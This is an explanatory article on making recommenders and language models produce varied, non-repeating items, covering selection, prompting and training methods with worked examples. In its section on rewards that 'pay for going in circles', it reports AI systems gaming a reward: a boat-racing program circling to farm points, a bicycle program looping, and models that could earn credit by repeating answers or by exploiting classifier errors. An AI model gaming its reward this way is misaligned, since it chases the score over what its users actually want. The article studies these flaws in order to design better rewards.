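MMR can handle both with a small change, which is to count the earlier items as already chosen when looking for the highest similarity. For a DPP, the standard approach is to score new items by the volume they add to the earlier ones. If the baker has seen only Golden Crust, a new name with a similarity of 0.95 to it keeps 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent, of its score, while a name with a similarity of 0.1 keeps 99 percent. The computation grows with the cube of the number of earlier items, so a history ten times as long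 takes about a thousand times as much.

Réda and colleagues propose B-DivRec, a method that needs less computation. For each candidate, it finds the most similar item in the user's history. If the two are closer than a chosen threshold, it subtracts the old item's arrow from the new one's, so a near-copy adds almost no volume and an exact copy adds none. At its strictest setting, the method affects only exact copies. In their tests, loosening the threshold increased variety across batches, but eventually it excluded so many items that relevance suffered and variety stopped rising.

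The methods were tested on artificial data, film ratings, a social network, and six collections of drugs that might treat new diseases. MMR did better than B-DivRec on the film data in both relevance and "effective diversity", the variety among only those recommendations that suit the user. B-DivRec had higher effective diversity on all six drug collections, but MMR's choices were more relevant on five of them. These comparisons used three or four simulated users for each real data set and batches of three items, so they can't show which method people would prefer.

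Speed matters only when choosing many items. MMR took 4.2 seconds to choose 900 items out of 1,500, while B-DivRec took 0.3 seconds, but MMR was faster at choosing five. Speed is therefore no reason to avoid MMR, the simpler method, when choosing ten names from a few hundred.

The same tests compared drawing sets at random with searching for the highest-scoring set. On one artificial collection, B-DivRec's average relevance was 0.51 with random draws and 0.61 with the search, and variety across batches was the same. The lower relevance of random draws may be another reason for the lost clicks in France. Ibrahim and colleagues chose random draws there so that the app would show new activities whenever a user refreshed the page. They say YouTube's system instead built its set greedily, which gives a new user the same first page every time.

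### Lists from a selector and lists from a language model

All of these methods remove an item from the pool once they choose it, so a recommender can show near-copies, or one film under two catalog numbers, but it can't list the same catalog entry twice. A language model writes its list instead of selecting from a pool, so it can repeat a title.

In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2025) got repeated items and incomplete lists from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Their plainest prompt listed what a user liked and asked for 50 recommendations. About 71 percent of the lists had repeats or fewer than 50 items. When the prompt included a few worked examples, about 44 percent of the lists contained duplicates. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model wrote so much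 text that it reached its length limit after about 26 items.

Telling the model to act as a recommender system and give only the names of its top 50 recommendations eliminated the duplicates. The researchers credit the role, but asking for only names also made the lists much shorter and easier to keep track of. Testing each change separately would show which one helped.

With that prompt, they compared GPT-4's first ten recommendations for each user with those of conventional recommenders. They measured diversity by how much of the catalog appeared in at least one user's list. GPT-4 covered 1,004 of 2,234 books, 944 of 1,507 musical artists and 553 of 1,862 films. The conventional system that was most accurate for music and films covered 831 artists and 744 films, so neither approach was consistently broader. For books, one conventional system covered 2,141 titles, but its recommendations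 were much less accurate than GPT-4's.

These figures measure variety across users, so a system could cover the whole catalog while giving each reader ten books by one author. GPT-4's accuracy is also uncertain, because earlier research that Di Palma and colleagues cite found that the model had memorized about 81 percent of a closely related set of film ratings.

### What the selector has to be given

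A program can select from a language model's output in the same way. For example, it can collect a few hundred bakery names from many calls, remove the repeats, convert the rest into embeddings and use MMR or a DPP to choose ten. The result depends on three things that neither method provides.

Which candidates count as varied depends on how similarity is measured. Ziegler and colleagues used Amazon's book categories, which in places sorted authors by the first letter of their surname, so two science fiction writers could count as more alike because both their surnames began with G. Pinterest added a measure of visual similarity to its home feed in 2025, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026). For bakery names, an embedding that mainly reflects meaning may treat Golden Crust and Gilded Crust as near-copies. That suits a baker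 looking for new ideas, but not one who has settled on the idea and is choosing the wording.

YouTube has since tested a method that starts from users' purposes instead of similarity between items. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a system that estimates the probabilities of several possible reasons for a user's visit. It fills the page one place at a time and updates the probabilities after each choice, so that the page serves several of the likely reasons. In live experiments, the system increased the number of daily users. This method comes closer to functional equivalence because it treats two videos as different when they serve different purposes, but somebody still has to define the possible purposes.

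The candidates matter just as much, since a selector can only choose from what is in the pool. The commercial search tool documented in Cyborg's *Max marginal relevance search* retrieves 20 documents by default and uses MMR to choose four. If the 20 most relevant documents are all copies of one press release, the user gets four copies. A pool generated by a language model can have almost as little variety. In Agrawal and Goyal's test, even 100 lists of ten often contained fewer than 50 different entries in total.

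It helps to draw candidates from different sources. In *Comprehensive List Generation for Multi-Generator Reranking*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had several programs each propose a complete list of recommendations, and another program chose among the lists. Adding a program helped more when its lists differed from the others. If three programs each have a 20 percent chance of proposing the best list, the chance that at least one does is 49 percent if their proposals are independent, but only 20 percent if they always propose the same list. For bakery names, this suggests using several models or quite different prompts, although models from different companies often give the same answers too.

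Someone also has to decide how much variety to seek. Carbonell and Goldstein let the searcher set λ, and Cyborg's tool sets it to 0.5 unless a programmer changes it. Réda and colleagues' system learns λ from a user's reactions over many rounds. For one user of the film data, λ rose to 1, so the system stopped selecting for variety. Relevance improved by 2.5 percent, and effective diversity fell by 1.3 percent. This method adapts to the person, but it needs a series of ratings first and doesn't adjust λ to what the person asked for.

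None of these methods can determine whether a request calls for variety. Suppose a company has 1,000 survey answers, of which 350 say "too expensive", and wants a representative sample of 200. A DPP would include that answer at most once instead of about 70 times, because two identical answers reduce a set's score to zero. The right method here is to draw the 200 answers at random.

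## Prompting a model for different items

A selector can only produce a varied set if its candidates are varied, so it helps to have the model generate more varied candidates. Users can do much of this by changing the prompt. The methods below are listed roughly from least to most laborious.

### One answer instead of many calls

The simplest way to get different items is to ask for all of them in one answer, because the model can then avoid repeating what it has already written. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model prompted 300 separate times for one travel destination produced only two different places, while a single prompt for a range of destinations with probabilities produced 35. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* reports the same pattern for product ideas. On a diversity score of one minus the average similarity between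 ideas, GPT-4o scored 0.679 when it wrote ideas in batches of 100, but 0.452 when each idea came from a separate session.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, collected 50 answers per question from each of 18 open models. The answers varied most when a model wrote all of them in one response. Liu and colleagues scored each model by adding up the quality of its distinct answers and dividing by the highest possible total. The best model differed from question to question. On prompts from real users, the best single model scored 23.8 percent, while choosing the best model for each question would have scored 33.0 percent. A program trained to predict the best model for each question scored 26.3 percent.

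A model can fit only a limited amount into one answer. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes trials with 8 to 256 items per answer. The researchers settled on far fewer for creative writing, because each item is much longer and a model can't reason over many whole stories at once.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose asking for probabilities along with the list: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." They base this on a theory of why models repeat themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If the people who rate a model's answers share this tendency, which the paper calls typicality bias, their ratings will favor conventional text even when an unusual answer is just as good.

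The paper expresses this as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the base model gives to an answer, a rough measure of how typical the answer is. The rating is then

reward = true quality + α × log *p*,

where α is the strength of the bias. Post-training seeks a high reward but also penalizes departures from the base model, with a strength β. The best compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to *p* × exp(reward/β). Substituting the biased reward turns this into

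*p*ᵞ × exp(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only *p*ᵞ matters. Any bias makes γ greater than 1, which favors the answers that were already most likely. Suppose three equally good bakery names have base probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. With γ = 2, these become 78, 20 and 2 percent. With γ = 5, the first name rises to 97 percent and the third falls to nearly zero.

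To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and their co-authors took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair addressed the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, so some of this preference may be for better writing.

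The paper's own data also suggest that the bias is only part of the cause. In tests with Tulu 3, an open family of models, the diversity score for poems was 45.4 percent for the base model, 20.8 percent after imitation training and 10.8 percent after preference training. About 70 percent of the drop came during imitation training, before raters' preferences directly shaped the model, and the pattern in Olmo 3 was similar.

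The new prompt is supposed to work because a model's most typical response depends on the kind of request. The most typical response to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while a request for several jokes with probabilities should produce a set that resembles the distribution of jokes the base model learned. In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for US states closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text.

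The next table compares the prompt with two simpler ones. The first three rows give diversity scores for 30 responses per topic. The last row gives coverage for 40 questions such as "Name a US state", with 100 responses each.

| Task | Separate calls | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
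| Valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |

The paper's headline figure, a 1.6- to 2.1-fold increase in diversity for creative writing, compares the last column with the first. But the plain list accounts for 59 to 95 percent of that increase, depending on the task. Human judges also saw a modest difference between the two kinds of list. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, they rated poems 2.07 with the plain list and 2.39 with probabilities, and jokes 2.93 and 3.01.

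Asking for probabilities takes almost no effort, so it is still worth trying. It also lets the user control variety, since asking only for responses below a certain probability made the answers more varied. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, whose answers tended to get worse. Quality also fell when one call had to produce too many items.

### Asking for more and defining a repeat

A user can also keep the earlier items in the conversation and ask for another. In NoveltyBench, this made models' answers as varied as people's, but Zhang and colleagues found that it covered only 51 percent of the valid answers, compared with 64 percent for a plain list. It also takes a separate model call for each item. Asking for several items per turn worked better, and a series of lists with probabilities in one conversation covered 71 percent.

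"Tell another joke" doesn't specify what counts as a different joke. The follow-up request in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) partly specifies this by calling for a different idea, approach or perspective and ruling out superficial rewording. It also tells the model to keep the original topic and format, so the model can't produce something different by ignoring the original request. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) requests a batch of prompts and defines "distinct" as a change in behavior or control style, so changing the nouns in the setting isn't enough. It then lists what should vary, including tone, structure and strictness. A baker asking for names could specify that two names are repeats if they differ only in spelling or a place name, or if they use the same image.

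### Planning before writing

In an early study of long lists, *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) tried 35 ways of getting GPT-4 to suggest products under $50 for college students. Most made little difference to how similar the ideas were. The average similarity was 0.377 with a plain prompt, 0.374 when the model was offered a tip and 0.368 when it was told to act as Steve Jobs. Including an article on brainstorming raised it to 0.387. An "extremely creative entrepreneur" prompt lowered it to 0.348, and adding to that prompt that no two ideas were the same and that all were extremely novel gave 0.354.

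The model did much better with a plan-then-revise prompt, in which it had to write 100 short titles, revise them to make the ideas bolder and more different, and only then write the descriptions. The similarity fell to 0.255, close to the 0.243 for ideas from a group of students. The comparison with other prompts favors this one, because it ran on a newer version of GPT-4 than most of the others. The researchers also discarded about 15 percent of the runs because the model had skipped the revision.

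They then gave the plain and plan-then-revise prompts to the same version of GPT-4. Each session generated about 1,200 ideas, 30 at a time, with all earlier ideas included in the prompt. Planning helped most between 100 and 500 ideas, and the difference was negligible after about 750.

Meincke and colleagues used the share of repeats to estimate how many different ideas each prompt could produce. With the plain prompt, 13.8 percent of the ideas were repeats, which implied a pool of about 3,700. Planning lowered the repeats to 11.7 percent and raised the estimate to about 4,700. In 1,200 random draws from 4,700 equally likely ideas, about 11.7 percent would be repeats. But the model was more likely to produce some ideas than others, and its draws weren't independent because its earlier ideas were in its input.

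The estimates also depend on the definition of a repeat, which was an embedding similarity of at least 0.8. Two sewing kits scored 0.82 and counted as one idea. A gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion scored 0.74 and counted as two, though many shoppers would call them the same idea.

Planning helped less in the 2026 follow-up, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, where it raised GPT-4o's diversity score only from 0.679 to 0.698. When the researchers skipped the plan and twice told the model to make each idea bolder, the score fell to 0.575, because many of the products acquired similar features, especially scents.

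*Gacha Decoding* describes a more detailed way to plan, in which the model makes a series of design choices and lists different angles that fit them. A fresh call then writes each item from its plan. A program can also assign the differences. *Lost in the Request* (2026) describes a program for rewriting emails that requests six versions at a time, each with a different framing from a menu. It discards unsuitable versions, then keeps the one whose opening words it has used least.

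### Random words and long searches

Putting something random in each prompt can also vary the answers. Agrawal and Goyal put a random word before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". Over 100 calls, the median number of different entries rose from 18 to 35 for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Strings of random letters helped Gemma as much as real words did, so the effect doesn't depend on the word's meaning. Adding ten words worked no better than adding one.

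For product ideas, the kind of randomness mattered more. With GPT-4o, random Shakespeare sonnets raised the diversity score only from 0.679 to 0.686, according to *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*. Random design constraints, such as requiring the product to fold flat into an envelope, raised it to 0.735. Random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised it to 0.757, close to the students' 0.773. Stranger personas, including Martians, produced stranger ideas, but the ideas still clustered together.

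In *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues use randomness for much longer searches, such as looking for a research topic or a wedding dress. Their 2026 method, Recoding-Decoding, puts a random noun before the request and starts each new sentence of the answer with the first three letters of a random common word. For a world history topic, the noun "food" and the letters "Pas" might lead to "Pasta and the silk road", while "sky" and "Tib" might lead to "Tibetan sky burials".

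GPT-5.1 was asked for five interesting battlefields 1,000 times. Ordinary calls produced 19 different battlefields, all in Europe and America, while Recoding-Decoding produced 1,307 from around the world. Ordinary calls are an easy baseline, since none included earlier answers. But in tests on 50 other topics, Recoding-Decoding also beat prompts that did include them. On some topics it was still producing new ideas at an almost constant rate after 1,000 calls, but on narrower ones, such as fashion accessories, it slowed down.

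Recoding-Decoding has a smaller advantage over verbalized sampling for short lists. On 100 NoveltyBench prompts, all five answers differed 95 percent of the time with Recoding-Decoding, 85 percent with verbalized sampling and 15 percent with ordinary calls.

The method needs a second pass to correct spelling, which doubles the number of tokens. Luo and colleagues leave out fact-checking at this stage because it can turn unusual answers back into conventional ones. Someone who needs real battlefields should check separately that they exist.

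### Reasoning in another language

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) change the language a model reasons in but keep its answers in English. They begin the model's reasoning with a short phrase in the chosen language, such as a translation of "Okay, the user is asking", and begin the answer with an English phrase.

In one study, four open models each gave 15 answers to every NoveltyBench prompt. With Qwen3-8B, about 4.3 of the 15 answers were different when the model reasoned in English, 6.2 when it reasoned in Hebrew, and 6.6 when it used a different language each time. Across the 14 languages other than English, the share of distinct answers averaged 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points higher than with English, depending on the model. Quality fell by only one or two points out of 100. The gains tended to be larger for languages whose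 internal representations in the model were further from English.

Mixing about 100 languages also slowed the rise in repeats as the number of answers grew to 200. This method takes more work than adding a word to the prompt because the user has to control how the reasoning begins, which is easiest with an open model.

### What asking for JSON changes

Developers often ask models to answer in a data format such as JSON so that programs can read the answers reliably. Parikh (July 2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested whether this changes the answers by giving 44 models 31 requests for a single word, with and without an instruction to reply in JSON. For "Pick a word", the JSON instruction raised the share of "serendipity" answers from 41 to 64 percent and reduced the number of different words from 52 to 36.

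XML, another common data format, had a similar effect across the 31 requests. YAML and CSV had no significant effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets made the models' choices slightly more varied. Using software to force the output to be valid JSON narrowed the answers hardly any further than just asking for JSON.

The main effect is that models agree more with one another. Only six of the 44 models clearly changed individually, all toward more common answers, and the variety within each model's four answers barely fell. Parikh also tested single words rather than lists, and used only one wording per format. Still, a developer who wants unusual items can avoid the risk by asking for a plain numbered list and converting it to JSON with a program.

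### A recipe for 200 distinct items

Suppose a baker wants a model to generate 200 different names to take to a naming agency. One request for all 200 may produce repeats and omissions, while 200 separate calls would keep returning the same names. A program can instead ask for 25 at a time and store the accepted names itself. Batches should be smaller for longer items, such as stories.

1. **Set the rule and the themes.** Decide what counts as a repeat, then have the model list a dozen themes, such as grains, early mornings and local history. Each batch gets one theme.

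2. **Request a batch.** Repeat the whole request every time. In early tests by Meincke and colleagues, ideas drifted off the subject when later prompts left out the target market. A prompt might read:

> Suggest 25 names for a neighborhood bakery, on the theme of early mornings. Two names are repeats if they differ only in spelling or a place name, or if they use the same image. Avoid the ideas summarized below. If you can't find 25 good names, give fewer.

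The last sentence follows *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026), whose prompt asks for 25 responses but tells the model to write "N/A" for any it can't provide.

3. **Update the summary.** After each batch, group the accepted names by image and give an example of each, such as "crusts and loaves, 14 names, including Golden Crust". This keeps the prompt short, so the model has less to compare. The program keeps the full list.

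4. **Check for duplicates.** Compare each new name with every accepted one, including those from its own batch. Exact matches after normalizing can go immediately. For the rest, use embeddings to find the few closest names, and have a person or a second model apply the rule to those pairs. Drop doubtful cases.

5. **Change the method when new names become rare.** Add a random noun to each prompt, then try another company's model. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, ideas pooled from four companies' models scored 0.763 for diversity, barely above the best of the four (0.756) but well above the worst (0.682). Pooling therefore helps most when nobody knows which model is best.

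6. **Stop at 200, or when the supply runs out.** A reasonable limit is two batches in a row with fewer than five new names each, after a change of method. One poor batch may only mean a poor theme.

The following run uses invented numbers.

| Batches | Method | Candidates | New names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | One theme per batch | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| 5–8 | New themes | 100 | 67 | 155 |
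| 9–10 | Random nouns | 50 | 24 | 179 |
| 11 | Second model | 25 | 4 | 183 |
| 12 | Second model with random nouns | 25 | 3 | 186 |

The program stops after batch 12 and gives the baker 186 names, with a note that the list is 14 short and that only seven of the last 50 candidates were new. At that rate, finding the missing 14 would take about 100 more candidates, and the baker can decide whether to continue.

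## Training models to give distinct items

Training changes how a model answers everyone, whereas a good prompt has to be included in every request. Rewards usually score one answer at a time, so a developer who wants good lists might score a whole list by counting its correct items. A serious flaw in this method is that it counts repeats. Suppose a doctor asks for three possible diagnoses, and pneumonia, bronchitis and tuberculosis would all be correct. A model that writes "pneumonia" three times scores 3, the same as a model that names all three.

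Uncertainty makes the flaw worse. Just as two comedies had a higher expected count than a comedy and a drama, listing pneumonia three times earns the most points on average if pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis. Training on this reward would therefore teach the model to repeat itself.

### Rewards that pay for going in circles

Reinforcement learning had this problem long before language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program steered into a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. In 1998 Randlov and Alstrom reported a similar case, in which a bicycle-riding program rewarded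 for progress toward a goal learned to ride in a loop.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and described a form that avoids them. Each situation *s* gets a number called its potential, Φ(*s*), and the program earns the change in potential when it moves to a new situation *s*′:

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

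where γ sets how much less a later reward is worth. Wiewiora (2003) explains that no cycle of situations can then produce a net benefit. With γ = 1, for example, a boat that goes from A to B to C and back to A earns Φ(B) − Φ(A) + Φ(C) − Φ(B) + Φ(A) − Φ(C), which is zero. The points for targets in CoastRunners don't have this form, and DeepMind (2020) notes that they changed the best strategy from finishing the race to circling.

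The same idea works for a list if the potential is the number of different correct items so far. The first "pneumonia" adds 1 point, a second adds nothing, and "bronchitis" adds another point. The total is the number of different correct diagnoses, which is what the doctor wants. The developer still has to choose an identity criterion, because a repeat that the program doesn't detect would also add a point.

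### Multi-Answer RL

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to reason about several answers together and list them in one response. They call the method Multi-Answer RL and released it in March 2026. They used a form of GRPO, a common training method in which the model responds to each prompt many times, 32 in this case. GRPO makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Here each response is a whole list of *K* answers, and its reward is

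[*a*₁ is correct] + [*a*₂ is correct] + … + [*a*ₖ is correct],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

This sum has the flaw described above, but a separate format reward, which the paper explains in an appendix, prevents the model from exploiting it. If any two answers in a list are identical after normalizing, the list loses its entire reward. The table compares this rule with a count of different correct answers for the doctor's request.

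| List | Sum alone | With the uniqueness rule | Different correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, pneumonia, pneumonia | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Pneumonia, pneumonia, bronchitis | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Pneumonia, gout, migraine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pneumonia, bronchitis, tuberculosis | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rule works but is crude. It ranks the second list below the third, although the second contains more correct diagnoses. That matters little with three answers, but in a list of fifty, a single accidental copy would cancel the credit for 49 good items. The rule also compares only text. For one patient, the paper shows answers that include both "pleuritis" and "pleurisy", two names for the same condition. In the diagnosis task, such synonyms pass the uniqueness check but earn little credit, because an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches an entry in the reference list.

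The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on three kinds of task. DDXPlus provides a patient's symptoms and history, and several diagnoses can be correct. HotPotQA-Modified contains trivia questions with one correct answer but leaves out some of the text needed to find it, so several guesses are reasonable. MBPP consists of short programming tasks that a model can solve in different ways. Each list in the next table has three answers. "One-answer training" means ordinary training with a reward for a single correct answer.

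| Task | Training and prompt | Correct answers | Different answers | Tokens | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One-answer training, three separate calls | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50% |
| Diagnosis | One-answer training, prompt for a list | 0.67 | 0.99 | 695 | 42% |
| Diagnosis | Multi-Answer RL | 0.79 | 1.00 | 677 | 42% |
| Trivia | One-answer training, three separate calls | 0.17 | 0.59 | 1,466 | 19% |
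| Trivia | One-answer training, prompt for a list | 0.23 | 1.00 | 551 | 17% |
| Trivia | Multi-Answer RL | 0.27 | 1.00 | 544 | 19% |
| Programming | One-answer training, three separate calls | 0.98 | 2.09 | 512 | 29% |
| Programming | One-answer training, prompt for a list | 0.95 | 1.93 | 695 | 35% |
| Programming | Multi-Answer RL | 1.35 | 2.98 | 235 | 49% |

*For separate calls, the last column is the accuracy of one answer picked at random. Different answers are a share of the list for diagnosis and trivia, and a number out of three for programming.*

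The paper defines the score for correct answers as the share of a list that is correct, but also describes it as the average number of correct answers per list. The programming scores above 1 must be average numbers, because a share cannot exceed 1. Scores within the same task can be compared under either definition.

For diagnosis, the prompt alone removed nearly all the repeats, raising the share of different answers from 0.62 to 0.99. Training then raised the score for correct answers from 0.67 to 0.79. One-answer training is still better for a doctor who wants only one diagnosis, because its answers are right 50 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the first answer in a list. First-answer accuracy also drops when the ordinary model gets the list prompt, so the list format probably causes the drop. In programming, Multi-Answer RL gave the best first answers and used less than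 half as many tokens as separate calls.

Training also helped when a user called the model repeatedly. The researchers collected 30 diagnoses per patient from each model, either in 30 separate answers or in ten lists of three. Together, the ten lists contained an average of about eight different diagnoses per patient, compared with about four for the separate answers.

They also trained versions that list two to five diagnoses. The score for correct answers fell from 0.78 with two diagnoses to 0.62 with five. If these scores are the share of listed diagnoses that were correct, as they appear to be, the number of correct diagnoses rose from about 1.6 to 3.1. None of these experiments tested a list of ten, let alone 200.

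In another version of the method, the model also states its confidence in each answer, and the reward subtracts the average squared error of those confidences. This could help a reader decide where to stop in a list. On diagnosis, the model's stated confidence that a list contained a correct answer differed from the share of lists that did by an average of 2 percentage points, down from 13. On the trivia questions, the gap stayed large, at 44 points. The model tended to give confidences that added up to 100 percent, though fewer than 30 percent of its lists contained the right answer.

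### Three programs, two methods

The paper's programming example shows how much the measured variety depends on what counts as a different answer. The trained model wrote three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. One converts both numbers to text and compares the lengths. Another divides each number by ten repeatedly and counts the steps. The third uses the same method as the first but stores the text in two named variables before comparing the lengths.

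Puri and colleagues count programs as different if their syntax trees differ, and storing a value in a variable changes the tree. The list therefore scores three out of three, although a programmer would see two methods. The average of 2.98 different programs may include many pairs that use the same method, so it doesn't show that the model usually finds three methods.

In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of the training itself. They point out that the uniqueness rule discourages direct copies but doesn't reward real specialization. In their experiments, the variety produced by Multi-Answer RL stopped growing early in training.

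Their alternative uses tasks in which quality has several parts, such as passing different tests of a program. It draws random weights for the parts, scores the list by its best answer under those weights, and averages the scores over many draws. Suppose a baker cares whether a name is memorable and whether it is easy to spell. One name scores 1 for memorability and 0 for spelling, and another scores the reverse. Listing either name twice gives an average of 0.5, the same as listing it once, because a copy never scores higher than the original. Listing both names gives 0.75.

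Under this reward, two answers count as the same if they score the same on every part. That suits a programmer who will run the candidates and keep the best, but it suits the baker less well, since two unrelated names can be equally memorable and equally easy to spell. The researchers trained models to list three answers, then measured the best result among many candidates. On four tasks, the method matched or beat the strongest alternatives, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

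### Multiplying quality by difference

The methods so far train a model to put several answers in one response. Other methods compare separate responses to the same prompt, which addresses the problem of a thousand bakers all receiving the same names. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their method Darling. For each of *n* responses it computes

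reward = quality × (number of other responses that differ from it)/(*n* − 1).

A trained classifier decides whether two responses differ in meaning.

The paper's example is four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its factor is 2/3. The remaining jokes each differ from all three others and keep their full quality score. Suppose the "bug" jokes have a quality of 0.9 and the others 0.7. Ordinary training would make the "bug" jokes more likely, because 0.9 is above the average of 0.8. With Darling, their scores fall to 0.6, below the new average of 0.65, so training makes them less likely and the other jokes more likely.

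Multiplying the two scores also means that a worthless response gets no reward for being unusual. If a developer added them instead, the score with the larger scale could dominate training.

The researchers applied Darling to two Llama models and repeatedly sent them each NoveltyBench prompt. For each version, the table shows the number of distinct answers and the share of comparisons won on AlpacaEval, a test of general quality. The distinct counts aren't comparable with those in the original NoveltyBench paper, because the researchers trained a new classifier that can process longer texts.

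| Model | Version | Distinct answers | Quality (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before extra training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Before extra training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% |

Ordinary training improved quality but reduced the smaller model's variety by more than half. Darling restored the variety and improved quality further. However, its reward classifier was trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier, so some of the gain may come from exploiting mistakes that both classifiers make. In a study with 22 annotators, Jain and colleagues found that the original classifier's outputs had a correlation of only 0.60 with people's judgments, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary embedding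 measure.

One of the paper's examples suggests what such mistakes look like. A user who wants to buy a leather wallet asks for one store to check first and says they don't need the whole thought process. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long list of reasons. Li and colleagues regard the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ, but both name the same store, and the user had asked the model to leave the reasons out.

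### Rewarding the volume of a set

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use the determinant that search and recommendation researchers use to choose varied sets. Their method, DQO, converts *k* responses into embeddings and puts the similarities in a table *L*. Training then increases

the sum of the quality scores + α log det(*L*),

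where α sets how much variety matters.

The determinant is better than the average distance between responses for detecting a set that uses only a few ideas. Suppose a model recommends a city four times and names two very different cities twice each. If the distance is 1 between the two cities and 0 between copies, the average over the six pairs is 0.67. Four different cities that are all 0.6 apart have a lower average, 0.6. Rewarding average distance therefore favors the list with copies, while the determinant is zero for that list and positive for the other. Chen and colleagues saw this effect when they trained models to recommend cities and sampled each one 100 times. With no reward for variety, the model kept recommending the same city. With average distance as the reward, it mostly recommended two cities, and with the determinant, its recommendations were the most varied.

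In practice, the logarithm of a determinant near zero is a huge negative number, which makes training unstable. The researchers therefore add 1 to each entry on the table's diagonal, written *L* + *I*. They also give each response credit for how much it adds to the others:

credit = α log [det(*L* + *I* for all the responses)/det(*L* + *I* without this one)].

These changes make training more stable, but a copy no longer earns zero. Two responses each earn 0.69α if they are completely different and 0.41α if they are identical. Five identical responses each earn 0.18α. DQO therefore discourages repetition but doesn't rule it out, and a copy of an excellent response can still earn more than a different but worse response.

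DQO also differs from *Poly-EPO* (2026) in that it credits each response individually. *Poly-EPO* gives every response in a set the same reward. This suits goals that only the set as a whole can meet, but it rewards a duplicate as much as the response that made the set varied.

### What newer methods reward and measure

Four methods from 2026 aim to increase variety in different ways. *Forty Shades of Blue* presents MoDA, in which one model responds to each prompt in several numbered roles. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, present DMPO, which adjusts how the model divides its probability among solutions. Springer, Advani and colleagues, in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, change the imitation stage instead of the reward. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (October), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, keep a record of the solutions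 a model has found and call their main method Re:Max.

| Method | What training favors | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| MoDA | Good responses that are far in meaning from their nearest neighbor | Embedding distance, Vendi Score and a classifier |
| DMPO | Equal probability for equally good solutions | Quality of the solutions |
| Annotations | The base model's range of subjects | Spread of settings, genres and other features of stories |
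| Re:Max | Every correct solution found so far, equally | Chance that two correct answers use different solutions |

MoDA gives the model instructions such as "You are role 1" and compares the responses from six roles. A response earns a diversity reward based on its distance to the most similar of the other five, so an exact copy earns none. The reward applies only if the response passes a quality threshold, which depends on how well the original model answered the same prompt. MoDA also penalizes long answers and formatting errors, as well as switching languages, which can raise the measured variety.

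When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained Qwen model named 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training. When it answered without first reasoning, its average embedding distance on four creative and scientific tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.42, and its accuracy on general tests rose from 63 to 73 percent. But the quality threshold didn't always prevent a drop in quality. With reasoning switched on, embedding distance on NoveltyBench tripled, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. In another example, six roles each named a book that often appears on lists of top books. All six titles were different, but four were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

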